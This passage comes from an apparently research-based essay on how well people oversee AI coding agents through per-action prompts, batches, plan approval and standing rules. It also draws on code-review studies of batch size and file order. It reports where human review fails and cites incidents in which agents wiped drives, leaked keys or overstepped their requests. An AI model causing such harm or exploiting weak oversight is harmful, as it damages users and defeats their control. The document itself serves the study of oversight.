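Harmful requests are rare, which could explain much of this difference. People searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*,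 untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. Targets are even rarer in real cancer screening and baggage checks, appearing in well below 1% of cases according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

One cause of the low-prevalence effect is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and start to do so too quickly. Another is that they demand stronger evidence before answering "yes". *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, and most attempts to reduce it have failed.

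Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while Hossain and colleagues measured a miss rate of 24% with their best screen. Rarity alone could produce a gap of this size. As a rough calculation, if rarity had quadrupled the testers' miss rate, they would have missed about 22% in a test where half the commands were dangerous. The closeness to 24% may be a coincidence, since finding a knife in an X-ray image isn't much like reading a shell command.

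The two experiments differed in other ways. Hossain's volunteers had nothing to do except review, whereas the prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers during other work. That difference would raise the volunteers' catch rate, but many of the violations they reviewed were harder to see, which would lower it. Measuring how much rarity contributes would require varying only the share of harmful requests, as Hossain and colleagues suggest.

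The catch rate of 75.8% came with a false rejection rate of 14.2%, which is another reason not to expect such a high catch rate in everyday use. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer with those two rates would refuse nearly 190 harmless requests for every harmful one they caught. Few people would keep that up for long. They would start approving requests they were unsure about, including some harmful ones.

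### Habituation

The low-prevalence effect and habituation are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. The low-prevalence effect depends on what share of the requests are harmful, while habituation depends on how many similar requests a person has already seen. *Safety Nudges* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people paid less attention to security warnings, and heeded them less, as the warnings were repeated.

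After enough approval prompts, a person can learn to approve commands without reading them. The prompts look alike, and the right answer is nearly always yes. Approving lets the work continue immediately, while refusing means explaining what the agent should do instead. A wrong approval often has no visible consequence at the time.

In the browser game, the threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, a command that runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". Players approved it 65% of the time, even though they could see in the log directly above the prompt that the script sent data to an outside server. Wauters also found that players improved at first but missed more threats towards the end of a game, although they may simply have been rushing to beat the clock.

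*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that if every request uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention, a system that asks about more actions can be less safe than one that asks about fewer. To estimate how strong this effect could be, suppose the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's figures is entirely due to habituation. A reviewer who sees every command in a long session will eventually catch 5% of the dangerous ones. If a filter removes most of the routine commands, the reviewer stays in the early part of the session and catches 17% of the dangerous commands that the filter sends to the reviewer. The filtered system then catches more overall if the filter sends on at least 30% of the dangerous commands. A fairly poor filter could meet that threshold, although both systems would still miss most of the dangerous commands unless the filter also blocked some itself.

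It is less clear whether batching would have the same benefit, because it reduces the number of prompts but not the number of actions to read. Batching should help if people become habituated to the prompt that interrupts them, but it may not help at all if they become habituated to lines that look like `update_supplier(...)`. None of these experiments compared the two.

### Repeated review of whole bundles

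Evidence from code review suggests that people can also pay less attention to large bundles. A pull request can contain many separate edits, and a reviewer usually gives one verdict on all of them, much like approving or rejecting a batch of actions. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. The reviews covered about seven months of 2025 and came from public projects with at least 100 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub.

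Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that the share ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Both shares are low because many reviews contain only comments. The average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

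The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't just seeing easier work. They also didn't become more lenient towards everyone, since the approval rate for pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

But Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and the agents received updates during the period. If their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the better explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Better code could also produce this pattern, though, because reviewers would approve more of it and have less to comment on, even if they read as carefully as before.

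They also considered workload. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that was probably waiting time, as would happen if reviewers had a backlog, and the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. A team that wants to detect habituation would need to log reading time separately and check whether the approved work was good.

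### When the command hides its effect

Reports of real damage show what happens when review fails or nobody reviews. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. In 158 reports, someone had suffered harm. The others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause harm.

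Some agents wiped entire drives or leaked passwords and keys. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss of at least some data.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that a failure of user review contributed to the problems described in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking them, which the researchers attribute largely to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't include enough information. (Some reports belong to both groups.) We can't calculate a catch rate from these numbers, because people rarely file a report when a prompt leads them to refuse a bad command. But the reports do suggest that per-action approval can fail by driving people to switch it off, which an experiment can't detect if everyone in it has to answer every prompt.

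A reviewer could read one of the 31 uninformative prompts carefully, understand every word and still approve a harmful command. A command such as `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code the file contains, but the prompt shows only the file's name. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine build command in a project that depends on malicious code. When the build runs, that code reads the user's private login key and changes the user's settings.

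Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent run commands but stages any changes to the user's files, so the user can see what the commands did. It asks beforehand only when the agent tries to read or change something sensitive, because nobody can undo the leak of a key. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other 3, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, but the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The user can review all the changes from a session in one batch, which would show the altered settings that the prompt for the build command had left out.

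## Approving in advance: plans and standing rules

A reviewer who approves a plan or sets a standing rule decides before the agent has proposed any particular action. This can save more waiting than batching, because the agent doesn't have to stop for the actions the decision covers. But the reviewer has to judge those actions without seeing their arguments.

### From investigation to an approved plan

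In the supplier job, the agent would first read the list, looking for errors and noting which records seem to be duplicates. It would then describe the steps it plans to take. The reviewer can edit these steps or send them back with comments, and the agent revises them until the reviewer accepts them.

Suppose the busy reviewer takes four minutes to get to the plan and one minute to read it. Approving the plan then delays the job by 300 seconds, compared with 1,760 seconds for batches of ten. Each rejected version adds roughly another five minutes, but there is nothing to undo.

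Rejecting a plan also gives the agent more information than refusing an action does. If the reviewer refuses one deletion during the job, the refusal may not show whether they object to deleting that record or to deleting records at all. Someone reviewing a plan can cross out the deletion step. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they deal with agents' permission requests. Their paper, *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommends that agent software let people distinguish between rejecting an action and rejecting an approach.

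### Errors that a plan exposes

The three-line plan for the supplier job hid all four mistakes. A fuller plan would give the reviewer more to work with:

> 1. Correct addresses, tax numbers and bank details from the latest document on file.
> 2. Email the suppliers whose details were doubtful and ask them to confirm the new details.
> 3. List every record that matches another record, then delete all the records on the list.

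A careful reader could find several problems here:

- **Wrong goal.** The department may have wanted duplicates merged so that their order histories survive. Step 3 would delete them.
- **Bad order.** The agent would change bank details first and ask suppliers about them afterwards.
- **Missing restriction.** Nothing in step 2 prevents the agent from attaching files to the emails.
- **Combined effect.** If two records match each other, both go on the list in step 3, and the agent deletes both.

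Fixing these problems could prevent some of the original mistakes, even though the reviewer hasn't seen those mistakes. If the agent emailed suppliers first, one of them might point out that the account number ending in 4471 is out of date. A ban on attachments would stop the agent from sending a price list to Harlow Ltd, and an instruction to keep one record of each pair would stop it from deleting both. This depends on the agent following the revised plan and on the reviewer noticing what the plan leaves out, which is probably harder than noticing a line that is wrong.

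A reviewer can't tell from a plan whether the agent will apply it correctly. "Keep one record of each pair" is a sensible instruction, but an agent following it could still mistake a live branch for a copy, as in action 37. Likewise, an agent told to use "the latest document on file" could misread a date and enter an old account number.

A reviewer also cannot tell from a plan what the agent will read later. If the reviewer approves updating bank details from suppliers' replies, that approval covers fraudulent replies as well as genuine ones. Misleading content that the agent reads before writing the plan is a little easier to catch, because it may lead to an odd step that the reviewer can question.

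### People trusted good and bad plans about equally

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people work with an assistant that plans first and then acts. The 248 participants, recruited online, each worked through six simulated everyday tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old language model. The assistant's plans for three of the tasks were flawed. In a currency task, for example, it put two transactions into one step, but it could carry out only one action per step, so it missed one of the transactions.

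The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 60. One group had no influence on the plan or the actions. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. A third did not edit the plan but checked each action before it ran, and could approve, comment on or replace it. The last group could edit the plan and also checked each action. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

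The table shows the researchers' rating (out of 5) of each original plan, what share of the 127 people who could not edit the plan distrusted it, and how often each group ended with a correct result.

| Task | Plan rating | Distrusted the plan | Correct: no involvement | Correct: edited plan | Correct: checked actions | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 16% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
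| Pay a credit card | 3 | 16% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 6% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 5% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 14% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 19% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Overall, people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because they were asked whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, and the flawed credit card plan usually did. Judged by outcomes, they did slightly better, distrusting 17% of the plans for the two tasks that nearly always failed without their involvement (currency and Japan) and 9% for the two that nearly always succeeded (alarms and flights).

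Participants could say they distrusted a plan but had no way to reject it, so these figures only resemble a catch rate and a false rejection rate. The flaws also threatened the task's success rather than safety, so the 13% isn't directly comparable to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, though the two are close.

Letting people edit the plans slightly lowered the average rating, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits improved the currency plan, although most people still missed its flaw, and made all three sound plans worse. People who could only edit the plan got the alarms right 75% of the time, compared with 95% for those who had no involvement. He and colleagues excluded four people who produced more than three poor plans each, so the study may understate how much editing harmed the plans.

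Participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Some complained that the plans were too detailed. They may have removed steps that looked redundant but contained information the assistant needed, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

Checking actions made a clear difference only for the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error the plan couldn't show. Per-action approval helped people catch this error, but it raised the share of correct results only from 6%, without any user involvement, to 23%.

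Across all six tasks, the groups' average success ranged from 47% to 56%, with no statistically reliable difference. Taking part in planning made the work more demanding and frustrating and lowered people's confidence in the plans, but it did not make people better at judging which plans to trust.

The experiment probably understates how well plan approval works. All three flawed plans covered what the task required, so nobody could catch a misunderstood goal, which is the error a plan should expose best. The participants also weren't reviewing plans for their own trips or television repairs. Someone reviewing a plan for their own job knows more about what they want and has more reason to read closely. However, the flaws were visible in the plans, and the bonus gave participants who could edit a reason to look for them.

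### What goes wrong after a good plan

Even if reviewers judged plans perfectly, many failures would remain. He and colleagues found that about a third of the cases in which the assistant had a top-rated plan (235 of 717) ended in a wrong result. In 49% of these failures, the assistant chose the right actions but got at least one argument wrong, an error reviewers can't see in a plan. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. But plans with one of the two lowest ratings led to a correct result only 1.8% of the time, so some errors in a plan are worth catching.

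Participants completed 1,488 tasks in total, and about 48% of them (roughly 710) failed. The 235 failures that followed a top-rated plan are about a third of all failures. However, the researchers deliberately chose three tasks with flawed plans, so the proportion would be different in ordinary use.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated planning from execution more directly. They studied agents that use websites by clicking and typing, on 104 tasks such as finding the opening hours of the nearest branch of a shop. To measure execution on its own, they gave the agents plans based on steps that human experts had marked as essential. Even with these plans, three small models completed only 36.4%, 29.2% and 17.3% of the tasks.

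The best model failed nearly two-thirds of the tasks even though a person had in effect written the plan. The study doesn't separate planning errors from execution errors when agents used their own plans. But when the best model wrote its plans in a formal planning language, it did only slightly worse than with the human plans, so better planning could have added little in that case.

All three models were cheap, and stronger agents would fail less often. That wouldn't necessarily change the balance between planning and execution failures, because stronger models may improve at both. A language model also judged whether each task had succeeded, which adds some error. Still, both studies suggest that plan approval can't replace checks on individual actions when an action with a wrong argument would do serious harm.

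The agents' plans did contain unnecessary steps, which a reviewer can spot much more easily than missing ones and remove before the agent carries them out. When the best model planned in ordinary language, it missed only 4% of the steps in the human plans, but 29% of its own steps matched none of the human steps.

The best model also took about 17% of its actions outside the website the task required, sometimes because the agent got stuck and turned to a search engine. Someone who had approved a plan to look up opening hours on a shop's website, for example, would be surprised to find the agent working on other sites.

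Aghzal and colleagues also let the agents replan after a failed attempt. The agents then succeeded substantially more often, even though their new plans resembled the human ones less. An agent may therefore write its most workable plan after starting the job, when the reviewer has already approved a different one.

### Planning everything first

Plan approval would have a serious drawback if agents did much worse when they had to plan a whole task in advance. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* with about 3,000 questions, most of which required several look-ups in databases or Wikipedia. One question was whether Instagram's parent company has more employees than Google. Some agents chose each look-up after seeing the previous result, while others wrote out the whole sequence first and revised it only if a look-up failed.

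Planning ahead rarely reduced accuracy. On one set of questions, GPT-5-mini answered 90.1% correctly when it planned ahead and 91.2% when it went step by step. Planning ahead also typically used a third to a half as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers usually charge for.

There were exceptions in both directions. Gemini 3 Flash answered 84.5% of another set of questions correctly when planning ahead. It answered only 69.1% correctly when working step by step, partly because it tended to repeat look-ups that had already failed. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, got 51.7% of the Wikipedia questions right when planning ahead and 61.5% step by step.

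The agents could revise the rest of the plan up to eight times when a look-up failed, so these results don't show that an agent can safely commit to a plan and never change it. If a reviewer had approved the original plan, each revision would require either another approval or permission to depart from it. The agents also only looked things up, so a bad step wasted some time but did no damage. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to remain useful when the agent has to explore or its environment is unpredictable.

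The plans in this study were also more precise than the descriptions people usually approve. They listed exact tool calls, in which an argument could stand for the result of an earlier call. In the supplier job, such a plan might include:

```
1  send_email(to=supplier 1040, text="Please confirm your bank details")
2  update_supplier(id=1040, bank_account=<number in the reply to 1>)
```

This is halfway between a plan and a batch. It lets the agent propose dependent actions together, which an ordinary batch can't do. The reviewer sees where the number will come from but not the number itself. That may be enough when the source is the department's own database, but when the source is an email reply, approving the actions means trusting whoever answers.

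### Why 39% is not a catch rate

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which seems likely because plans appear less often, are written in ordinary language, and concern what the user wants built. People who ask for a plan have usually decided that the job needs some discussion.

But requests for changes also count as rejections, and they alone could produce a high rate. If each version of a plan has a 39% chance of rejection, users reject about 64 versions for every 100 they accept. Some users may also change their minds after seeing their request written out as steps, which is useful but different from catching a harmful action.

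In the experiment by He and colleagues, most people who could edit plans did so, but their edits lowered the average quality. The 39% therefore shouldn't be read as the rate at which reviewers catch faults. To measure that rate, someone would have to put known faults into plans and count how many people objected to those specific faults.

### Standing rules and the choice to be asked

A standing rule is broader than a plan because it can apply to jobs nobody has thought of yet. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* also tested such rules on its simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the request. Of the 113 participants, 34 approved each action themselves, 35 set rules in advance, and 44 worked with an automatic reviewer that allowed eight actions and asked about the other ten.

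The people who set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the day's actions belonged to none of these classes and ran without a prompt.

| | Per-action approval | Automatic reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the request that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
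| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower for people with rules than for people who reviewed each action, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 32 points. The difference between people with rules and the automatic reviewer was 14.5 points, but this estimate was less certain.

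After randomly assigning people to groups, the study recruited more people only for the group with rules, which is a weakness. But among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the gap between rules and per-action approval was even larger, at 25 points, so the late additions don't explain it.

The rules settled few decisions in advance. Of the 140 rules people set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The group that set rules had 7.1 fewer prompts per person than the per-action group, but 5 of those were for actions outside the four classes, so people's own choices removed only about two prompts per person.

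This also helps explain why rules saved so little time. People with rules spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, 44 seconds less than the per-action group. But setting up the rules took about 31 seconds, which left a saving of 13 seconds, well within the margin of error. On a second day like the first, the same rules would need no new setup, so the saving could be closer to 44 seconds.

Rules would save more time if reviewers were busy elsewhere. The participants were already at the screen, so the rules had little waiting time to remove. If each prompt went unanswered for four minutes, 7.1 fewer prompts would save about 28 minutes.

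The "ask" rules alone don't explain why protection got worse. People with rules were prompted about 199 of their 245 unrequested actions, while "never" rules blocked another 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. People with rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% in the per-action group. If they had refused those 199 as often as the per-action group refused the same actions, about 61% of all the unrequested actions would have been blocked, slightly more than with per-action approval.

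Part of this gap may exist because people strict enough to choose "never" for private information no longer saw those requests, so they couldn't refuse them. But this can't explain the whole gap. Thirty-one of the 35 people chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of them approved the airport lounge pass. Even if the four who didn't choose "ask" had all refused the pass, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 32% under per-action approval.

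People may have felt already protected by their rules, or they may have been less suspicious because they had just told the assistant to ask. The experiment can't show which explanation, if either, is right. People in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so asking users about this wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Broad classes make decisive rules difficult

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable because, in three of the four classes, the simulated day included both requested and unrequested actions. "Never delete" would have stopped the agent from removing a duplicate itinerary as requested, while "allow deletion" would have let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The "never" rules that people set blocked 11 requested actions.

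In the private information class, by contrast, both actions went beyond the request, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Yet only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". They couldn't know what the day would contain, and a general ban might have seemed excessive. Across all classes, people had answered "never" before the task to examples matching 56 of the unrequested actions they later saw, but they approved 24 of them.

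A rule also works only if the software can tell which actions it covers. The participants' prompts used categories that the researcher had checked by hand. In a separate test, a language model classified 120 tools from their names and descriptions. With a "never" rule for each class, it would have missed 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools that the rule didn't cover. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary stops to 7%. Standing rules in a real product might therefore protect people less than they did in the experiment.

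Narrower rules could let people make more decisions in advance. If someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the software could suggest a rule allowing messages to that recipient and keep asking about new recipients. In the supplier job, "never email suppliers" would block all ten emails, and "allow emails" would let the price list through. "Never attach a file to an email to a supplier" would block only the email with the price list.

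### The rules people set in practice

Claude Code users have a different habit from the people in the experiment. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere.

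Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. The share of users with a very broad rule was about 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second. Either way, many users had given up most of the protection that shell prompts offer. Also, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

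People may broaden their rules in response to prompts, which would explain the difference from the experiment. The participants chose their rules before seeing any prompts, when "ask" seemed to take no effort. A programmer who has already answered a hundred prompts knows how much effort they take. A single rule allowing Python also prevents many future interruptions, while writing a rule for each harmless script would take repeated work.

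It is risky for software to learn rules from past approvals, because people may approve requests without considering them carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. About 48% said they read requests carefully, though people may well overestimate their own care. The researchers warn that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue and shouldn't be treated as evidence of a stable preference.

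The survey also suggests which boundaries people would like to set in advance. About 62% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, 59% ruled out email and other personal information, and 56% ruled out administrator access to the machine. Software could express these as "never" rules without knowing much about the task. Other preferences depend on the task. For instance, 67% said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, but the same command can fit one task and not another. A plan can help by stating what the task should involve.

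Deletion falls somewhere in between. Although 69% of respondents said they were less likely to allow it than other actions, only 23% would never allow it. One interviewee asked the agent for its reasons, preferred to carry out justified deletions personally, and kept backups. A blanket rule would reflect little of that judgement, but one that allowed deletions only in backed-up folders might reflect some.

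People's rules may still permit things they say they would never allow. Someone who wants to keep an agent away from passwords could have a rule that allows every Python command, and a Python script could then read any password file the user can open. To prevent this, the user would have to explicitly exclude those files in the rule or run the agent where it couldn't reach them.

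## Choosing the size of a batch: evidence from code review

The supplier job used batches of ten only as an illustration. None of the experiments on agent approvals described so far varied the number of actions in a batch, so they can't show how many is too many. The nearest field where researchers have studied the effect of size is code review. A code reviewer checks a *change*, a set of edits to a program's files, for *defects*, or errors in the code. Changes vary in size as batches do, from one line to several thousand.

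### The Cisco study and the 200-line limit

Programmers often hear that they shouldn't review more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. This limit comes from a study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006. SmartBear, which made the review software Cisco used, analysed the data and summarised the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews*. Over ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product before it went into the shared codebase. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

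The reviews worked much as they do today. Reviewers saw the old and new code side by side in a web browser, commented on particular lines and logged defects separately from other comments. The author fixed the defects and uploaded the change again, and nobody could add it to the codebase until all its reviewers agreed. The software recorded the number of lines, person-hours and logged defects. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, stressed to Dr. Dobb's that these were lightweight reviews of production code, without meetings, printouts or stopwatches.

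SmartBear judged the reviews by *defect density*, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density dropped sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines, so SmartBear called 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Density also dropped when reviewers read faster. SmartBear advised against reading more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and concluded that someone reading more than 1,000 an hour probably wasn't looking at the code at all.

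The third recommendation was to stop after 60 minutes. This is largely arithmetic, since reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour. SmartBear adds that many other studies have found that performance drops after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated work.

If the 3.2 million lines are those submitted for review, Cisco's average review covered 1,280 lines, so its developers can't have kept to these limits. Developers still seem to find 200 lines restrictive. When Kudrjavets and Rastogi asked practitioners for the largest review they would accept, the median answer was 800 lines, twice SmartBear's maximum.

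### Why defects per 1,000 lines cannot settle the matter

Five defects found in 100 lines is a density of 50 per 1,000. Five defects found in 1,000 lines is a density of 5 per 1,000. SmartBear would take the second figure as a sign of a less effective review, but whether it is depends on how many defects were there to find:

| Change | Defects present | Defects found | Catch rate | Found per 1,000 lines |
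|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lines | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 lines, equally error-prone | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| 1,000 lines, mostly routine | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 |

The last two rows have the same density, but the reviewer missed 95 defects in one and only 5 in the other. The Cisco data can't be used to tell these cases apart because nobody knew how many defects the code contained.

A large change can have fewer defects per line for ordinary reasons. Renaming a function or moving a block of code to another file can alter hundreds of lines with little risk of error. SmartBear itself expects at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines in new code but only 20 to 30 in mature code, so defect density can halve even if the reviewer is just as thorough.

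The result for speed has a further problem, which follows from how density is calculated:

```
defects per line  =  defects per hour  ÷  lines per hour
```

According to SmartBear, reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, and found more only when they had fewer than 150 lines to read. If the hourly rate stays near 15, defect density has to fall as reviewers read faster, from 37.5 defects per 1,000 lines at 400 lines an hour to 15 at 1,000 lines an hour. A graph of density against speed would therefore slope downwards whether the fast reviewers were careless or were reading easy code at a sensible pace.

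SmartBear did recognise this ambiguity in one part of the study. In about 15% of reviews, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change, and reviewers found barely any defects in those changes. SmartBear thought that authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. It examined a random sample of 300 of these reviews and chose the first explanation, partly because reviewers often argued with the notes.

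So SmartBear treated low defect density as a good sign when authors had written notes, but as a bad sign when the change was large. The article describes no similar check of the large reviews. People may well miss more defects in large reviews, but showing this requires a study in which the researchers know how many defects there are.

### Reviews with a known number of defects

The relevant measure is the share of defects that reviewers find, which code review researchers usually call *effectiveness*. It corresponds to the catch rate for harmful actions. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used one such measure, defect removal effectiveness, to study reading speed. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and allowed for other factors that could affect both speed and quality. The programs came from the Personal Software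 Process, a method in which developers review their own work. This is quite different from approving an agent's actions, because the developers already know what they meant to do.

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, ran an experiment that comes much closer. They took three real changes to a text editor and added defects, so they knew how many each contained. Fifty people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed all three with no time limit. The density column below is calculated from the other figures and isn't in the original paper.

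| Change | Lines shown | Separate parts | Defects present | Average found | Catch rate | Found per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.76 | 59% | 57 |
| Large A | 490 | 15 | 9 | 3.16 | 35% | 6 |
| Large B | 233 | 21 | 10 | 3.50 | 35% | 15 |

Reviewers caught a smaller share of the defects in the large changes, so SmartBear was right about the direction of the effect. But density exaggerates the difference. It fell by almost 90% between the small change and change A, while the catch rate fell by about 40%. Density was also more than twice as high for change B as for change A, although reviewers caught the same share of defects in both.

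Change A had twice as many lines as change B, so the number of lines can't explain why both were harder than the small change. A was mostly a reorganisation and contained a lot of moved code. B added a search feature with more complicated logic, spread over more places. Reviewers went through B at about 520 lines an hour and A at over 1,200, fast enough that SmartBear would have doubted they were looking at the code.

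The changes contained different defects, which could distort a comparison of overall catch rates, so Baum and colleagues also compared one type of mistake across changes. In the small change, a line of code passed a column's old and new positions to another part of the program in the wrong order. One of the large changes contained two mistakes of the same type. Reviewers found the mistake in the small change 76% of the time, and the two in the large change 38% and 32% of the time.

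Tiredness probably wasn't the main reason people missed more in the large changes, although the small change always came first, when they were fresher. Half the reviewers saw the large change with the swapped arguments second and half saw it third, and both groups found these two mistakes about equally often. The experiment may understate how much people miss in large changes, because only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the small review completed the other two, and those who gave up were probably less patient readers than those who finished.

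A swapped argument is a *delocalized* defect, one that is impossible or much harder to find without combining information from several places. The double deletion in the supplier job is similar, because action 39 looks fine until someone connects it with action 35. Baum and colleagues tested the working memory of 45 of the reviewers with a standard task, remembering letters while doing sums. Reviewers with better scores found somewhat more delocalized defects (a correlation of 0.24) but no more of the other defects.

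### Splitting a change

These results suggest that people review small changes better than large ones, but dividing 40 actions into four batches of ten doesn't reduce the total amount to read. If the reviewer handles all four batches in one sitting, the last one may get as little attention as the last ten actions in a single batch of 40.

Baum and colleagues' data give some reason to expect this. On average, reviewers spent 30 minutes on the first large change they saw and 21 minutes on the second, and the defects they found fell from 3.68 to 2.98. The order was random, so the second change wasn't consistently easier. Starting a new review evidently didn't restore the time and attention reviewers had given the first.

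The most direct test of splitting is a smaller experiment, reported in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019). In it, 28 people reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a simple arcade game, containing three defects that the researchers had inserted. The changes served two unrelated purposes, giving one enemy new behaviour and moving some code that all the enemies shared. Half the participants received everything in one pull request, and half received two, one for each purpose.

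| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 |
| False reports of defects | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 853 s | 802 s |

Splitting the change reduced the number of false reports, but it didn't help people find more defects or noticeably change the time they took. In one false report, a reviewer of the combined change objected that only one class in the program used a certain method, when several others used it too. People who received separate changes also looked for more context before judging the code, which may be why they misread it less often.

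A false report is roughly like refusing a harmless action, so separating unrelated actions might lower the false rejection rate. But the evidence for this is based on seven false reports in total. The researchers also compared several outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and the difference in false reports (p = 0.03) would not be statistically significant after a strict adjustment.

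The result for defects is even less certain. With 14 people in each group, the margin of error by a rough calculation runs from a 26 percentage point fall in the catch rate to a 12 point rise, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. The participants were also a mixed convenience sample of 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students, all volunteers.

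Perhaps the most important limitation is that the combined change was only 100 lines, half of SmartBear's recommended limit, so there may have been little overload for splitting to relieve. The experiment didn't test whether splitting a larger change, such as one of 500 lines, would help. The results are therefore compatible with those of Baum and colleagues, and together they give no assurance that splitting a long list into short ones will raise the catch rate if one person reads them all in a row.

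### The first file and the last

An item's position can also affect whether a reviewer catches it. Most review tools list files alphabetically. Slides published by Never Work in Theory (2022) cite research in which reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and nearly 40% of their moves were to the next file in order.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether the order of files matters in code review. Their 106 participants reviewed a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. Two of the files contained a defect. The researchers put one of these first and the other last, and swapped them for about half the participants.

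One defect was an unchecked corner case. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a discount, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program calculate the wrong shipping cost for the UK.

| Defect | Found when first | Found when last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

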